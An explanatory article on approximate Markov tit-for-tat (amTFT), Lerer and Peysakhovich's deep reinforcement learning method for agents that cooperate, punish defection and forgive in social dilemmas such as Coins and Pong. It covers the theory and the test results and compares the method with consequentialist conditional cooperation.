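# amTFT: Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agents for complex social dilemmas

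## Social dilemmas, tit-for-tat and why self-play falls into defection

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) is a method for building artificial agents that cooperate with a partner, punish the partner for cheating, and then return to cooperating. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich of Facebook AI Research introduced it in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. amTFT is based on tit-for-tat, a simple strategy for a game with two possible moves. The hard part is extending tit-for-tat to games where cheating takes many moves, none of which looks like cheating by itself.

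Lerer and Peysakhovich first posted the amTFT paper as a preprint in July 2017 and last revised it in March 2018. Between those dates, they submitted it to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) along with a companion paper, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*. A reviewer who received both complained that they introduced the same altered game of Pong in nearly the same words. The review is in a collection of ICLR reviews on Hugging Face. The companion paper became a poster at the conference, but the amTFT paper is not on the list of 2018 papers on the conference's site (ICLR, 2018).

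### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player can gain by acting in a way that lowers the players' total payoff. In *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) describe it as a tension between one's own interests and those of others, which they consider common throughout economic and social life.

The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the version that Lerer and Peysakhovich use, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's payoff first:

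| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −s, 1+w |
| **Defect** | 1+w, −s | 0, 0 |

Both w and s are positive. Defecting gains a player w more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and avoids a loss of s if the other defects. A selfish player therefore defects whatever it expects the other to do, and two selfish players get 0 each when they could have had 1 each. One-sided defection must also lower the total payoff, so 1 + w − s must be less than 2. With w = 0.5 and s = 1, for instance, a single defector reduces the total from 2 to 0.5.

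The Prisoner's Dilemma goes back to early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row to see whether players learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could have gained by changing only its own move. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

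In a game of a hundred rounds, unlike a game of one, a player can base its next move on its partner's last. How much that helps depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a patient player.

### Tit-for-tat and Grim trigger

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It became famous around 1980, when it won the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

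Lerer and Peysakhovich want to keep four of tit-for-tat's virtues. Tit-for-tat is clear, because a partner can work out the rule after a few rounds, and nice, because it opens by cooperating. It is also provokable, because it answers a defection by defecting in the next round, so a permanent defector exploits it exactly once. Finally, it is forgiving, because it cooperates again after one cooperative move from the partner.

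Together these give the partner a reason to cooperate. A player who cheats a tit-for-tat player once and then returns to cooperation gains w now but loses 1 + s in the next round, so it ends up worse off whenever δ(1 + s) is larger than w. A player who cheats forever gains w now but loses 1 in every later round, so it ends up worse off whenever δ is larger than w/(1 + w). With w = 0.5 and s = 1, any player with δ above one third does best to cooperate.

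So two patient tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium as long as neither makes a mistake. But if player A defects once by accident, B copies the defection in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles every round after that. Each player's payoff alternates between 1 + w and −s, averaging 0.25 a round with the numbers above, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

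B could end this by overlooking A's mistaken defection. At δ = 0.9, doing so is worth 10 to B over the whole future, while following tit-for-tat is worth about 3.2. B therefore does better by breaking its own rule, so its threat to retaliate is not quite credible. For this reason, game theorists use a stricter notion of equilibrium called *subgame perfection*, which requires that neither player would want to depart from its strategy after any possible history, including one with mistakes. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that two tit-for-tat players fail this test. Making the players more patient does not help, because retaliating is worthwhile only if w is at least δ(1 + s), and cooperating in the first place is worthwhile only if w is at most δ(1 + s).

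Grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner first deviates and then defects forever, makes the threat credible. In the usual textbook version, a player's own deviation also triggers defection, so both sides defect for good after any slip. Defecting is the best reply to a partner who will always defect, so neither player has a reason to return to cooperation. Cooperation between two such players then holds whenever δ is at least w/(1 + w). But a single accidental defection forfeits all later gains from cooperation. This is a serious defect in an agent that runs on neural networks, which only approximate the right action and will sometimes miss it. The amTFT agent instead punishes for a limited number of steps.

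### Coins, a dilemma without a defect button

The rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma define which move is cooperative. In most real conflicts of interest, cooperation is less clearly defined, so Lerer and Peysakhovich use Markov games to model them more closely. A Markov game moves through a series of states. At every step both players choose an action, and each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state depend on both actions.

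Their running example is Coins, a game in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The state consists of the players' positions and the coins' positions and colours at a given moment.

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its choice of action, possibly with some randomness. Once both players have a policy, one can ask how well each will do from any given state x onwards. The answer for player 1 is the value of that state,

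$$V_1(x) = \mathbb{E}[r_0 + \delta r_1 + \delta^2 r_2 + \dots]$$

where r₀ is player 1's reward at the present step, r₁ its reward at the next, and so on. The Q function answers a slightly finer question. It gives the expected future reward from taking one particular action a now and following the given policies afterwards:

$$Q_1(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[r_0 + \delta V_1(x')]$$

with x′ for the state that comes next. Suppose that the red player stands one square away from a blue coin. In red's Q function, the step onto that square carries a reward of 1. The loss of 2 appears only in blue's Q function, and a red player that learns from its own rewards alone has no reason to take it into account.

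A rough calculation shows how closely Coins resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. It assumes one red coin and one blue coin, and that when both players want a coin, each is equally likely to reach it first. If both leave the other's colour alone, each collects 1. If both go for every coin, each expects to gain 1 from picking up one coin on average and to lose 1 because the other player takes its colour half the time, for a total of 0. If only one player goes for both coins, that player expects 1.5 and the other expects −0.5. These are the payoffs in the table above, with w = s = 0.5.

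The resemblance is only in the payoffs, because no single action in Coins means "defect". A step to the left may bring red closer to a red coin, a blue coin, or both. Whether red is defecting depends on which coin it is heading for, and that may not be decided yet. Red could also defect only occasionally, taking one blue coin in ten and leaving the rest. Because defection in Coins is a pattern of play over many steps, copying the partner's last move is not a useful way to reciprocate.

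Leibo and colleagues (2017) had made much the same complaint about the two-move game a few months earlier, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They argued that cooperation and defection are labels for policies, that cooperativeness can come in degrees, and that a player can often see what the other is starting to do and react before it has finished. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments for such games, still follows their definition of a sequential social dilemma, which sorts whole policies into cooperating and defecting ones and then sets payoff conditions for them. For example, mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection, and a higher payoff than cooperating while others exploit you.

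### Why selfish learners do not find cooperation

When agents train in Coins by playing against each other (self-play) and each learns from its own payoff, both end up grabbing every coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich see two obstacles to getting cooperative agents from self-play, which is the obvious method.

One reason self-play falls into defection is that agents may lack memory of past behaviour. The board in Coins shows only current positions, not who took whose coin earlier. Two games can reach the same board even if the blue player has stolen five red coins in one and none in the other. A red policy that looks only at the board has to treat both blue players identically. It therefore cannot punish the thief, whose Q function will favour taking the coin. Adding a summary of past conduct to the agent's observations, or using a network with its own memory, can fix this.

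Memory makes reciprocity possible, but selfish learners may still settle on defection. To show this, Lerer and Peysakhovich gave each agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a memory of one step, so it could base its move on what both players had just done. Tit-for-tat needs no more memory than that. They also started each game as if both players had just cooperated, which should have helped, but agents trained by self-play still failed to learn strategies that maintain cooperation.

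The payoffs from the rough count of Coins make the reason easier to see. When w and s are both 0.5, a cooperative move lowers its player's immediate payoff by 0.5, whatever the partner does. The only possible benefit is a better response in the next round. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after a cooperative move and with probability q after a defection. A player gets 1.5 more when the partner cooperates than when it defects, so the expected discounted gain from the cooperative move is 1.5δ(p − q). This exceeds the immediate loss only if p − q is larger than 1/(3δ), which means the partner must already be reciprocating by a good margin.

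An untrained partner does not do that, since its moves hardly depend on the past and p is about equal to q. Neither does a partner who always cooperates, because p and q are then both 1. A selfish learner has every reason to defect against either one. This is probably why the head start did little good, since a remembered round of mutual cooperation does not help a learner whose partner does not act on what it remembers. Learning does not push p and q apart either. Defecting brings an immediate gain after either kind of move, so p tends to fall along with q. The benefit of punishing defectors and rewarding cooperators comes from changing the partner's behaviour, and a learner that treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment does not take that benefit into account.

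This can be consistent with the well-known evolutionary models in which tit-for-tat and its relatives spread through a population of defectors, because those models describe a different process. They contain many players at once, and a mutation can produce a complete reciprocator in one jump. A few reciprocators can then do well by playing one another. At δ = 0.9 and s = 1, a tit-for-tat player earns 10 over a whole game with another of its kind and loses 1 to a permanent defector, who earns 0 against other defectors. It therefore does better than the defectors if slightly more than one in eleven of its games is with a fellow reciprocator. A pair of agents in self-play has no such group to start from. Each has one partner and changes its policy in small steps that increase its payoff against that partner's current policy. The finding about pairs is therefore the relevant one for training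 agents through self-play.

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore build cooperation into their agents instead of waiting for it to emerge. Their work differs from two related lines of research. Algorithms based on the folk theorem, the result that patient players can sustain many cooperative outcomes through threats, look for equilibria across repetitions of a game, whereas an amTFT agent has to reward and punish within a single game. Leibo and colleagues vary the learning environment and track the social behaviour that results. Their agents learned more aggressive policies when resources were limited, according to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Lerer and Peysakhovich take the environment as given and ask how to design one good agent for it, without control over who the partner will be.

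## How amTFT detects defection and sets the length of punishment

amTFT judges a partner by how much the partner gains from its moves. Before the game, Lerer and Peysakhovich train one pair of policies to cooperate and another to defect. During the game, the agent follows its cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what the partner has gained by departing from cooperation. When the total passes a limit, the agent defects for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

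### Training the two policies

Both pairs of policies come from self-play, and only the rewards differ. Each learner receives its own payoff when the defecting policies are trained, and the sum of both players' payoffs when the cooperative policies are trained. With the summed reward, a red player who takes a blue coin gets 1 − 2 = −1 and learns to leave blue coins alone. Because the learners share one reward, neither has to reward or punish the other, and training avoids the obstacle that keeps selfish learners from finding reciprocity.

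Each pair contains one policy for each side of the game. The agent plays the policy for its own side and uses the other as a model of how a cooperative partner would act. It does not train with its actual partner, whom it meets for a single game.

### The debit

At each step the agent observes the partner's action a and works out aᶜ, the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the same state x. The debit is the difference in value to the partner:

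$$D(x,a) = Q_2^{CC}(x,a) - Q_2^{CC}(x,a^C)$$

Here the partner is player 2, and CC means that both players follow the cooperative policies afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 + w instead of 1. Later rewards are the same in both terms, so the debit is w.

In Coins, a theft can take several moves. Suppose the agent plays blue and its partner plays red. A red coin lies two steps to red's right and a blue coin two steps to its left, no new coins appear, and δ is 0.9. If red cooperated, it would collect the red coin on its second move, which is worth 0.9 at the start, but it walks left toward the blue coin instead.

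- The first step left takes red away from its own coin. If red cooperated from then on, it would collect that coin two moves later than before, for a value of 0.729. The debit is 0.729 − 0.9, or about −0.17.
- The second step takes the blue coin. Red gets 1 immediately and can still collect the red coin later, for a total of 1.656. Turning back would have been worth 0.81, so the debit is about 0.85.

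No single debit has to recognise the whole manoeuvre. If one discounts the two debits to the start and adds them, the result is 0.59, which is exactly what red gains by the detour. The sum always works out this way because the values of the intermediate states cancel. This is how amTFT deals with defection that consists of a pattern of play. (The agent adds the debits without discounting them, so its own total is slightly different.)

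Blue's loss of 2 points plays no part in the debit and matters only for training the cooperative policy.

The agent estimates a debit using rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. It copies the current state into a simulator and runs the game forward many times with the action the partner actually took, and many times with the cooperative action instead. After that action, both players follow the cooperative policies. The debit is the partner's average discounted reward in the first set of rollouts minus its average in the second.

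A Q function learned in advance would supply both values without simulation. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that such a function is hard to train and that rollouts take a lot of computation. The function is probably hard to train partly because the debit depends on accurate values for the states that follow a theft, and two cooperators playing each other rarely visit those states.

Small errors also accumulate when debits are added up. If a learned Q function overstates the debit by 0.01 at every step, an innocent partner has a balance of 1 after a hundred steps. Rollouts are noisy too, but with an accurate simulator and long enough runs their errors average out to zero, and more rollouts make the errors smaller.

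### From debit to punishment

The agent adds each debit to a balance W and cooperates as long as W is no larger than a threshold T. Once W exceeds T, it looks for the smallest number of steps k for which punishment would cost the partner more than αW. The multiplier α sets how far the cost must exceed the gain. The partner's loss from a punishment phase of k steps that begins in state x is

$$L_k(x) = V_2^{CC}(x) - V_2^{D_kC}(x)$$

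where DₖC means that both players defect for k steps and then cooperate. The agent can estimate this with rollouts as well. It then plays the defecting policy for k steps, resets W to zero and returns to cooperation. The final paper's pseudocode gives the required loss as αW in one place and αT in another. The examples below use αW, since αT would be zero whenever T is zero.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.5, δ = 0.9, α = 4 and T = 0, one defection brings W to 0.5, so the partner must lose more than 4 × 0.5 = 2. The partner loses 1 for each step of mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation, discounted for delay. Its loss is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 after two steps, which is too little, and 2.71 after three, so k is 3.

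With T = 1, the first two defections go unpunished. The third brings W to 1.5, which raises the required loss to 6 and k to 9. Higher thresholds lengthen the punishment quickly:

| T | Defections before punishment | W | Loss must exceed | k | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 | 6.13 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 8.15 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | none | none |

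The last row has no solution because the partner loses only 10 even under permanent mutual defection. A very tolerant agent therefore cannot also make the partner lose a large multiple of its gain.

A higher T protects innocent partners from punishment over noisy estimates and occasional slips, but it also lets a partner keep whatever it gains below the threshold. With T = 1, a partner that defects in the first two rounds and then cooperates forever gains 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and is never punished.

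A higher α gives a margin of safety in case the agent underestimates the partner's gain or overestimates the harm that punishment does. But punishment also hurts the agent, which forgoes as much as its partner during the nine steps in the second row.

### The guarantee and its proof

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under certain conditions, a partner cannot gain by cheating an amTFT agent. The proof assumes exact values and no slack (T = 0). If the punishment is long enough, the partner's best reply is to follow the cooperative policy while the agent cooperates and the defecting policy while the agent punishes.

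The proof fixes the agent's rule, so the partner faces a single-player problem of choosing the best actions in an environment whose state includes the number of punishment steps remaining. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the best reply to tit-for-tat the same way, with two states, one for each move tit-for-tat may make next. When rewards are discounted, a plan for such a problem is optimal if no single departure from it, followed by a return to the plan, brings a gain. The proof therefore needs to check only one-step deviations in each phase.

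During cooperation, a deviation gains the partner D immediately. Punishment begins at the next step, in state x′, so its cost counts for only δ times as much. The deviation does not pay if

$$V_2^{CC}(x') - V_2^{D_kC}(x') > \frac{D(x,a)}{\delta}$$

on average over the states x′ that may follow. The paper prints the two values on the left in the opposite order, which would require a punishment that leaves the partner better off. The proof needs the order given here.

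The partner cannot shorten the punishment phase by cooperating, because k is already fixed. The proof assumes that defecting is the partner's best reply during this phase, so the partner cannot gain by deviating then either.

In the example above, the gain divided by the discount factor is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A single step of punishment lowers the partner's payoff by 1, so one step would be enough. Setting α to 4 and punishing for three steps therefore protects against errors that the theorem's assumptions rule out. With exact values, any α of at least 1/δ would be enough.

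Longer punishments become necessary when the partner is less patient. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. At δ = 0.6, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 7.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.81, so one round of retaliation is not enough to deter defection.

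In the same game, a partner gains 2 from one defection, and each step of mutual defection costs it 2 before discounting. Two steps of punishment cost 1.92 in present value and three cost 2.35, so amTFT's condition gives k = 3, which deters the partner. For any δ above one half, the Grim trigger threshold in this game, some finite k deters the partner. amTFT can thus deter every partner that Grim trigger deters, without giving up on cooperation forever.

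### Conduct during punishment

The July 2017 version of the paper contained an idealised Markov tit-for-tat that kept judging the partner during punishment, which made it closer to ordinary tit-for-tat. The final amTFT sets the punishment length k when punishment starts and ignores the partner's conduct until it ends. This makes the loss from punishment easy to calculate, but it also gives a permanent defector a new opportunity after every punishment phase. With T = 0 and k = 3, such a partner defects against a cooperating agent once every four steps, whereas it could do so only once against a tit-for-tat player.

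amTFT can also be compared with win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Suppose two such players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident. A has done well and defects again, while B has done badly and switches to defection. Both now get 0, so they return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Deliberate defection is unprofitable as long as δ is larger than w, which is amTFT's condition with k = 1.

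The partner in the amTFT theorem behaves similarly, defecting while the agent punishes it and returning to cooperation when the agent does. But two amTFT agents that each keep their own balance can end up punishing at different times. Suppose T = 0, k = 3, and A defects by accident. B then punishes for three steps. A is still cooperating during the first of these, so it records B's punishment as a defection and starts its own punishment phase one step later. When B returns to cooperation, A has one step of punishment left, which B records as a new defection. The cycle repeats indefinitely, and the players never cooperate at the same time.

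This does not contradict the theorem, which describes the best reply to amTFT. A second amTFT agent does not play that reply because it cannot recognise that it is being punished. A positive T makes such cycles less likely. With T = 1, one accidental defection leaves W at 0.5, which is below T, so no punishment follows.

### Testing the premises

The theorem requires cooperative policies to be interchangeable. If two pairs of policies both maximise the total payoff, then combining one player's policy from the first pair with the other player's policy from the second must also maximise it. Coins comes close to meeting this requirement, because leaving the other player's coins alone works with any partner who does the same. Driving fails it, because drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but one who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. Peysakhovich and Lerer make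 the same assumption in their companion paper and note that without it the players have a coordination problem as well as a temptation to cheat.

amTFT tolerates differences in style among interchangeable policies. Suppose the cooperative policy would reach a red coin by going up and then left, but the red partner goes left and then up. The actions differ from the first step, but amTFT compares values, and both routes bring the same reward at the same time. The true debit is therefore zero, and errors in the rollouts cancel on average. A clumsy partner that takes a longer route to its own coin also gains nothing, so amTFT doesn't punish it.

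amTFT also assumes that defecting is the partner's best reply during punishment. This is certain in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the partner's moves have no effect on later states. It is less clear in Coins, where a partner that knows punishment will end in two steps might do better by walking to a good position for the cooperative phase than by chasing one more coin. The defecting policy comes from games in which the conflict never ends, so it may miss such opportunities. If the partner finds a better reply, it loses less from punishment than the agent calculates. A large α can make up for a small difference.

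Punishment must also make the partner worse off than cooperation does. Because the cooperative policies maximise the total payoff, this condition can fail in an unequal game. If cooperation pays the agent 3 per step and the partner 0.5, while mutual defection pays each of them 1, the partner prefers to be punished, so no value of k will deter it from defecting.

The agent also needs a simulator that it can start from the current state of the game, and it must observe the partner's actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer concede that amTFT is complex or impossible to implement when players see only part of the game, and that it needs very precise estimates of possible outcomes. The agent must also know the partner's rewards to train the cooperative policies and calculate debits. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues state that their generalised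 version of amTFT requires this knowledge during both training and deployment.

These requirements are fairly easy to meet in a board game with published rules, but much harder when the partner is a company or a person whose payoffs the agent can only guess. If the agent thinks a blue coin is worth nothing to red, it will calculate a debit of zero or less for every theft.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, object that amTFT relies on known rewards and chooses between only two policies prepared in advance. They argue that pure cooperation and pure defection are not obviously well defined in general, and that reciprocity should cover the range of behaviour between them. They also want a method that extends beyond two players. Their own agents learn to match how nicely others behave, without direct access to the others' rewards.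 They acknowledge that these agents did not reach amTFT's near-perfect cooperation in Coins, and suggest that prepared policies are an advantage when a designer can obtain them.

The difference between the two approaches matters most when a partner harms the agent without gaining anything. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma could have a third move that gives the partner 1 against a cooperator, just as cooperation does, but makes the agent lose 5. The partner's Q value is the same for this move as for cooperation, so the debit is zero and amTFT will go on cooperating however often the partner repeats the move. If the partner sacrifices some of its own payoff to harm the agent, the debit is negative and W falls, which leaves room for a profitable defection later.

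The debit ignores harmful moves that don't benefit the partner because its purpose is to take away a selfish partner's reason to cheat, and such a partner has no reason to make those moves. Eccles and colleagues instead define the niceness of an action by its effect on the other agent's expected return, compared with what that agent could normally expect in the same state. An unusually harmful action therefore scores badly whether or not it benefits the player who takes it. But because the comparison is with the partner's usual conduct, a partner that is always equally harmful would not stand out on this measure either.

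## What the tests in Coins and Pong showed

The guarantee behind amTFT assumes exact values, but neural networks and rollouts give only estimates. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore tested whether the agent still cooperates and deters cheating when it runs on trained networks. In Coins and an altered Pong, they paired amTFT with cooperators, defectors, Grim trigger players and other amTFT agents.

### The games and the measures

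For Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich used a 5×5 board and repeated the whole training 100 times from new random starts. These replicates matter because networks trained separately for the same goal behave differently, and amTFT has to cope with partners it did not train with.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle to return a ball and scores when the other player misses. The game is normally purely competitive, and *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that take in both images and text, uses it that way. Lerer and Peysakhovich turned it into the Pong Player's Dilemma by changing the rewards so that the player who scores gains 1 and the other loses 2. Each point lowers the players' total payoff by 1, so they do best together by rallying without ever scoring, for a total of 0.

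Agents learn Pong from pixels. In the companion paper, Peysakhovich and Lerer give the network a picture of 42 by 42 pixels and the change since the previous frame, which shows where the ball is heading. After 38,000 games, agents trained on the summed reward hit the ball straight back and forth, while selfish agents try to win every point. In the amTFT paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich used 18 replicates for Pong, and in both games they ran 1,000 matches for each pairing of strategies.

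Lerer and Peysakhovich summarise each strategy X with three measures. S₁(X,Y) is the average payoff of a player using X against a partner using Y, and S₂(X,Y) is the partner's average payoff. C is pure cooperation and D is pure defection.

$$\text{Self-match}(X) = S_1(X,X)$$

$$\text{Safety}(X) = S_1(X,D) - S_1(D,D)$$

$$\text{Incentive}(X) = S_2(X,C) - S_2(X,D)$$

Self-match is how well a strategy X does with another player using X. Safety is how much better or worse a player does against a defector by using X instead of defecting too, so it is usually negative. The incentive is how much better the partner does by cooperating with X than by defecting. For tit-for-tat in 100 undiscounted rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.5 and s = 1, self-match is 100, safety is −1 and the incentive is 98.5.

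### Results in Coins

| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Pure defection | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

amTFT keeps over nine tenths of the payoff from full cooperation, loses much less to a defector than a pure cooperator does, and is the only one of the three that gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

The first two rows also show that the trained agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 68 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 2 − 58 = −56 and the defector gets 68 + 41 = 109. If we rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is 1 and mutual defection is 0, w is about 0.62 and s about 0.88, so both temptation and risk are larger than the rough count of coins suggested. The payoffs would fit a defector that collects 68 coins of its own colour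 and takes 41 of the cooperator's, leaving the cooperator 26. Such a defector takes about three in five of the cooperator's coins, whereas the rough count assumed half.

The incentive of 33 also lets us estimate how a defector fares against amTFT. A cooperator probably earns between 63 and 68 against an amTFT agent, so a defector would earn between 30 and 35. This is far below the 109 it would get against a pure cooperator, but far above the 2 it would get against another defector. The defector evidently gains a lot from the new chances to steal after each punishment phase. Defecting against amTFT is a poor choice mainly because cooperating earns about twice as much.

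### The price of forgiveness

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a strict Grim trigger player, which treats any unexpected action as a deviation. It scored much like a pure defector, probably because separately trained networks differ in harmless details, such as the route to a coin. A cooperative partner that picks the expected action 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of doing so for 50 steps in a row. Almost every match therefore turns into permanent defection early on, although neither player has tried to cheat.

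A Grim trigger that looks at the value of the partner's actions, as amTFT does, avoids most of these false alarms. In an earlier version of the paper, with T = 1 and α = 4, such a player earned 48 against its own kind and −1 against a defector. amTFT earned 63 and −14. (The −14 corresponds to the safety of −16 above, since two defectors get 2 each.)

Forgiveness therefore gained amTFT 15 points with its own kind and lost it 13 against a defector. If an agent meets only its own kind and pure defectors, amTFT does better than the value-based Grim trigger as long as at least 47% of its partners are its own kind.

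### Results in Pong

The evidence for amTFT is weaker in Pong, partly because the published numbers disagree. The appendix to the amTFT paper lists the payoffs for each pairing, so readers can recalculate the measures in the main results. The captions of the appendix's Coins and Pong tables appear to be swapped. Every point scored in the Pong Player's Dilemma lowers the players' combined payoff, so the table in which two cooperators both earn large positive payoffs must belong to Coins.

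| Source for amTFT in Pong | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich, main results | −1 | 2.5 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich, appendix payoffs | −4 | 0 |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | −5.2 | 2.6 |

The incentive for the strict Grim trigger also differs, at −18 in the main results and −15 in the appendix. Rounding to whole points cannot explain gaps this large.

The disagreement over the incentive matters most, because an incentive of 0 would mean that amTFT's partner earns no more by cooperating than by defecting. The companion paper's results, which come from separately trained agents, agree with the main results here, so a small positive incentive is more likely. On safety, the companion paper's results are closer to the appendix, so amTFT probably loses four or five points to a defector in Pong rather than one.

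### Teaching a learner to cooperate

A positive incentive shows only that a partner scores higher by always cooperating than by always defecting. The partner might do even better by cheating occasionally. To see what strategy a selfish partner would learn, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new selfish learners in Coins against agents with fixed strategies.

Learners exploited a pure cooperator, as expected from its incentive of −41, but learned to cooperate with amTFT. This is good evidence for the strategy, because the learners were free to look for ways to cheat it and still learned to cooperate. It also fits the explanation of why self-play fails, since amTFT, unlike an untrained partner, reciprocates from the first game.

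However, the learners needed many games with the same kind of partner. A partner who meets amTFT for only one game has to know its rule beforehand or work it out as they play.

Lerer and Peysakhovich did not get the same result in Pong, where training is harder in at least two ways. A new player must learn to return the ball before it can choose between rallying and scoring, and an amTFT partner that uses rollouts has to simulate the game repeatedly during tens of thousands of training games. So there is no similar evidence from Pong that a partner free to try anything would end up cooperating.

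### Judging a partner by results

In October 2017, three months after the first version of the amTFT paper, Peysakhovich and Lerer posted a paper on a simpler strategy called consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC). A CCC agent tracks its own average reward instead of its partner's actions. It cooperates while this average stays above a threshold and defects otherwise.

The threshold lies between two long-run averages. One, ρ_CC, is the agent's reward per step when both players cooperate. The other, ρ_CD, is its reward when it cooperates and the partner defects. With a leniency λ between 0 and 1 (written α in the paper, but unrelated to amTFT's multiplier), the threshold is

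$$T = (1-\lambda)\rho_{CC} + \lambda\rho_{CD}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with s = 1, the two averages are 1 and −1. A leniency of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.8.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in an endless game, if the partner follows the cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. They also prove that if the partner's actions keep the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner can get no more than it would from mutual defection.

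The proof requires the game to be *ergodic*, meaning that the long-run reward for each pair of policies does not depend on where the game started. With a cooperative partner, the agent's average reward then settles above the threshold, and its total reward pulls further ahead of what the threshold requires until bad luck is very unlikely to erase the lead. From then on, the agent stops defecting for good. If the average instead settles below the threshold, the agent ends up defecting at every step. Because the defecting policies form a Nash equilibrium, the partner then cannot do better than to defect too.

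The theorem does not cover a partner who exploits the agent slightly but keeps the agent's average just above the threshold. In the example, a partner that defects in slightly less than one round in ten never triggers a lasting punishment and, with w = 0.5, earns almost 1.05 a round instead of 1. In a repeated two-move game, λ is exactly the share of rounds in which a partner can keep defecting without lasting punishment. amTFT's threshold is instead a fixed total that does not grow with time, so a partner's small gains eventually trigger a punishment, however far apart they are.

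A CCC agent resumes cooperation when its average reward recovers, so its partner can shorten the punishment by giving it extra reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". An amTFT agent's punishments have a fixed length, so apologies have no effect on it.

Real games are too short for the agent to rely on long-run averages, so it simulates a batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a defector. At each step it compares its total reward so far with a mixture of a low percentile of the totals from the cooperative games and the cooperator's average total against the defector. The low percentile allows for bad luck, an awkward starting position and a partner whose cooperative policy differs slightly from the agent's. Unlike amTFT's rollouts, these simulations do not depend on what the partner does, so the agent can run them once before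 the game.

### Fishery, where the partner's actions are hidden

Peysakhovich and Lerer built a game called Fishery to test CCC where amTFT cannot work. Two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. Each side is a 5-by-5 grid, and neither agent can see the other's. Young fish appear and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one is worth 3.

An agent that catches a young fish therefore gains a reward of 1 but may deprive its partner of 3. Cooperators leave young fish alone. The partner cannot see the catch, only that fewer mature fish arrive, which may also be chance. amTFT cannot calculate a debit here without observing its partner's actions.

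The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents for each reward scheme and used games of 1,000 steps in the tournament. The CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators, soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them, and earned high payoffs with one another. The hidden half of the lake also made training harder. An agent's own side of the lake looks the same whether it has eaten a young fish or let it go, although letting it go is much better for the pair. Learning methods that estimate the value of what the agent sees could not find the cooperative policy, so the researchers used a method that adjusts the policy directly from the rewards.

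### Expected harm or actual harm

CCC can also play games in which everything is visible. In Coins, on a larger 8-by-8 board, it did as well as tit-for-tat strategies that look ahead. Peysakhovich and Lerer then compared CCC with amTFT in two versions of the Pong Player's Dilemma. In the ordinary version, the player who misses the ball loses 2. In the risky version, that player has a one in ten chance of losing 20 and otherwise loses nothing, so the expected loss is still 2.

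| | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Pong** | | | |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| **Risky Pong** | | | |
| CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

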